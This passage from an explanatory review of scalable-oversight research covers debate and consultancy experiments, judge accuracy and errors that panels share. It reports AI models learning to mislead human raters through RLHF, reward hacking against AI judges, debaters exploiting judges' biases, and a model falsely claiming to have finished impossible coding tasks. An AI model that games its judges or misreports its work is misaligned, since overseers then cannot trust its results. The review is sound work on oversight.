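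Scientists have often corrected such misjudgements. For example, physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but experiments and the theory of relativity later led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that there may not be time for such corrections in safety assessment, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

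They also expect people to miss more of the errors in research by AI agents than in research by people. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. In the ten-subtask example, a judge who scored 80% on ordinary material might therefore score lower on material from a system trained to win her approval.

Combining the verdicts is also difficult, because their errors may have a common cause. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if half of each paper's risk comes from an assumption that all ten share, that chance is at least 10%. Papers by AI agents may share many such assumptions, because the agents have the same training and often the same weights. Bowkis and colleagues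 point out that debate is of limited help here, because it treats a conclusion as a logical argument built from separate steps and has no good way to combine probabilities that depend on each other.

This argument is about future systems, and the paper does not measure how often judges fail on such subtasks. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research. One experiment they propose uses tasks that experts can judge easily and non-experts can't. Researchers could measure how much each method helps the non-experts, using the experts' verdicts as the right answers. The experiment requires tasks on which experts agree, so it would exclude many of the subtasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

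### Judges who check and judges who defer

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate close to assisted evaluation. A strong AI model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it had not chosen. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

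Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The improvements were 7 to 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, and they came mostly from the judge rejecting more of the incorrect solutions.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that only the successful pairings met. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. In one unsuccessful pairing, gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

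Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis based on only five pairings. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a single criticism, at least on problems like these.

All the judges were AI models, but the second condition matters for human panels too. If five people each accept what the critic tells them, their votes agree because they have the same source, and the panel provides no more evidence than the critic alone.

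### Human judges of debates

Early experiments often hid the relevant evidence from the human judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When AI models argued, debate had no advantage (78% against 80%), partly because the models of that time quoted less useful evidence.

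Individual judges' accuracy varied widely around these averages. The two best judges were right about all 36 human debates they judged between them, and the better half all reached at least 90%. If every judge's true accuracy were 84%, a pair chosen in advance would get all 36 right about once in 500 attempts. Some of the gap could still be luck, because these two were singled out after the results were known. If the differences are real, choosing judges well could matter as much as choosing between debate and consultancy. A judge with 90% accuracy would get all ten of ten independent subtasks right 35% of the time, compared with 17% for a judge with 84% accuracy and 5% for one with 74%.

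*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the text from the judges, and found that people judged more accurately than AI models under every method it tested. Results like these partly reflect the evidence debaters supply, and don't show how well debate works when the judge can already see all the evidence and has to reason about it.

People's advantage over AI models may not last either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-analysed earlier work in which simple forms of assistance had seemed to succeed. They found the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. They also cite a finding that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, and so became less accurate.

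Two more recent studies used questions that judges already had beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Reading a debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 was the AI model in both the debates and the consultancies. Some people then discussed the question with other judges or with two AI models and answered a third time. The table leaves out a group whose second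 question differed from the first. The group sizes can be worked out from the published percentages.

| Group | People | First answer correct | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

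Carro and colleagues emphasize the statistically significant gain of 16 points in the second row, but that group started about ten points lower than the others. People who are partly guessing tend to do better on a second attempt if they were unlucky on the first, so some of the gain may be chance. Across all three groups that read a debate, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That estimate is more cautious but still encouraging, since consultancy produced no gain.

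An accuracy of 59% on a choice between two statements is a weak basis for supervision, though. A judge at that level would get ten subtasks in a row right about once in 200 attempts. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were more accurate, at 74%. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have experts verify them, so some of the answers they counted as wrong may be defensible.

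The same data provide a small test of the jury theorem. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people in the debate group and the human discussion group into 72 panels of about three. Before the debate, individuals were right 47% of the time and the majority 43%. Afterwards, individuals were right 61% of the time and the majority 62.5%. As the theorem predicts, voting lowered accuracy when individuals were right less than half the time and raised it when they were right more than half the time, although differences this small could be due to chance. The paper lists voting among the most successful methods, with a gain of 19 points. Most of that gain came from the debate and the low starting point, since voting added only about two points to the final accuracy.

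Discussion between people did not improve accuracy. It can also make their errors less independent. Carro and colleagues saw this in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way 54% of the time.

Debaters can also exploit errors that judges share. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or other rhetoric designed to exploit a known bias. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was arguing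 for the true culprit.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues kept only versions that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But training might similarly select for successful rhetoric. If rhetoric reduced the share of people who choose the right side from 57% to 48.4%, large panels would be more likely than small ones to reach the wrong verdict. A bias toward longer answers would have the same effect.

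### Rewarding what convinces the judge

Judge accuracy is not the only measure of a method that developers intend to use for training. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who believed everything an AI system told her would be highly accurate as long as the system was usually right. Yet a false answer would earn the system as much reward as a true one. They propose to measure the difference directly:

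agent score difference = ln(judge's belief in the true answer when an AI system argues for it) − ln(judge's belief in the false answer when an AI system argues for it)

If a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the argument for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing the argument for that one, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities is 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, the difference is 0. In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and one AI judge, debate gave true answers the largest advantage, while consultancy gave them a smaller advantage than the judge's own opinion did before it heard any argument.

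Concern about rewarding persuasion grew after *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to raters. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. If a rater misses an error, the answer earns the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces whatever helped the error go unnoticed.

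Later work found the same problem with AI judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that models trained on their own judgements, without reference answers, can learn to give answers that the judge approves rather than correct ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate as a possible remedy, using mathematics problems with known answers. Training one model directly on an AI judge's scores led to *reward hacking*, in which the model earns high scores without solving the problems properly. Training two models to argue against each other reduced it. Carro and colleagues mention another experiment in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge.

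These results are promising, but the judges were AI models and the researchers could check every answer. Recent models also still misreport their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite an OpenAI test with impossible coding tasks, in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. A person can show that such a claim is false by running the code, but can't check a judgement about an experiment's relevance that way.

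### Arguments that allow for human error

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Researchers at UK AISI have outlined one in which training through debate makes AI systems honest, provided debate supplies a trustworthy reward. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) identifies systematic human error as a weak point of that argument and suggests a form of debate that would tolerate a limited amount of such error.

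In Irving's version, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may also choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human judge's answers to them with any he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument holds even if people are wrong about up to that fraction of questions, and nobody has to know in advance which ones.

This standard is demanding because the ten-subtask argument would fail if Bob could change even one verdict. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai suggests that Alice might struggle even with a much stronger argument. If Bob chooses his set after hearing the statement, the questions that bear on it might be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and he could replace the human answers to all of them.

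The bound also depends on which questions ε refers to. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally encounter. If a debate asked ten such questions at random, the judge would have about a 90% chance of making no mistakes. But skilled debaters might steer the debate toward unusual questions, and all ten could fall within the 1%. Irving therefore considers measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters ask. Researchers can observe those questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

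Wei Dai also asked how anyone could test a bound on human error when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that researchers could sometimes compare people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams who had more time. Otherwise, they might raise ε until the system could no longer do useful work, then lower it a little. He conceded that this second method would set the tolerance by what is practical rather than what is safe. The comparison with expert teams would also miss any error the teams shared with everyone else.

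*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop abstract, proposes accounting for human error when training the reward model. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how likely a rater's label is to match what she really values, given her knowledge and her ability to judge the response. In its test, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained in the usual way.

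A simple version of the idea multiplies the gap between two rewards by the rater's estimated reliability. Suppose response A is accurate, response B is not, and A's reward should be higher by 2. A rater who can check the facts would choose A 88% of the time, and one who can hardly check them, with a reliability of 0.2, only 60% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on the second rater's choices would learn a gap of 0.4, while the adjusted model could recover the full gap of 2.

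The adjustment works only as well as the estimate of reliability. It also requires that the less reliable rater still picks the right answer more often than not. If she mostly picks persuasive but false answers, the adjusted model will make her error larger, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies a gap in the wrong direction by five.

### Questions without a right answer

The jury theorem assumes that a right answer exists. There is a right answer to whether a program contains a bug, and to whether an AI system is scheming, even if nobody can find out for certain. But how far a chatbot should go to stop people from relying on it depends partly on what one values.

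Suppose 55% of the people in a pool want stricter limits and 45% do not. In a panel drawn at random from that pool, the majority will favour stricter limits 59% of the time if the panel has five people, and more than 99.9% of the time if it has 1,001. The arithmetic is the same as for a factual question, but here a larger panel only measures the pool's opinion more precisely. Large panels from a pool split 45% to 55% would reach the opposite verdict just as reliably, so no panel size can settle which pool a developer should train toward.

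People can disagree because someone has the facts wrong or because they weigh values differently, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. If two experts make contradictory claims about what an experiment shows, at least one of them is wrong. But two psychiatrists may both understand a case perfectly well and still disagree about how to weigh a user's independence against the risk of harm.

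Many subtasks contain both kinds of question. To decide whether an answer is harmful, a judge has to predict what a user might do after reading it and then weigh the danger against the benefit. Decomposition can separate these two steps. Debate, expert advice and larger panels could all make the prediction more accurate. They might also change how people weigh the danger, but accuracy doesn't apply to that judgement.

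For that part, developers have to decide whose values count. They could appoint a representative panel and treat its vote as a decision, as in Coyne's authority model, or allow different services to apply different standards. If they treat the whole subtask as factual, they will count the minority's values as mistakes, as Dawid and Skene's method can.
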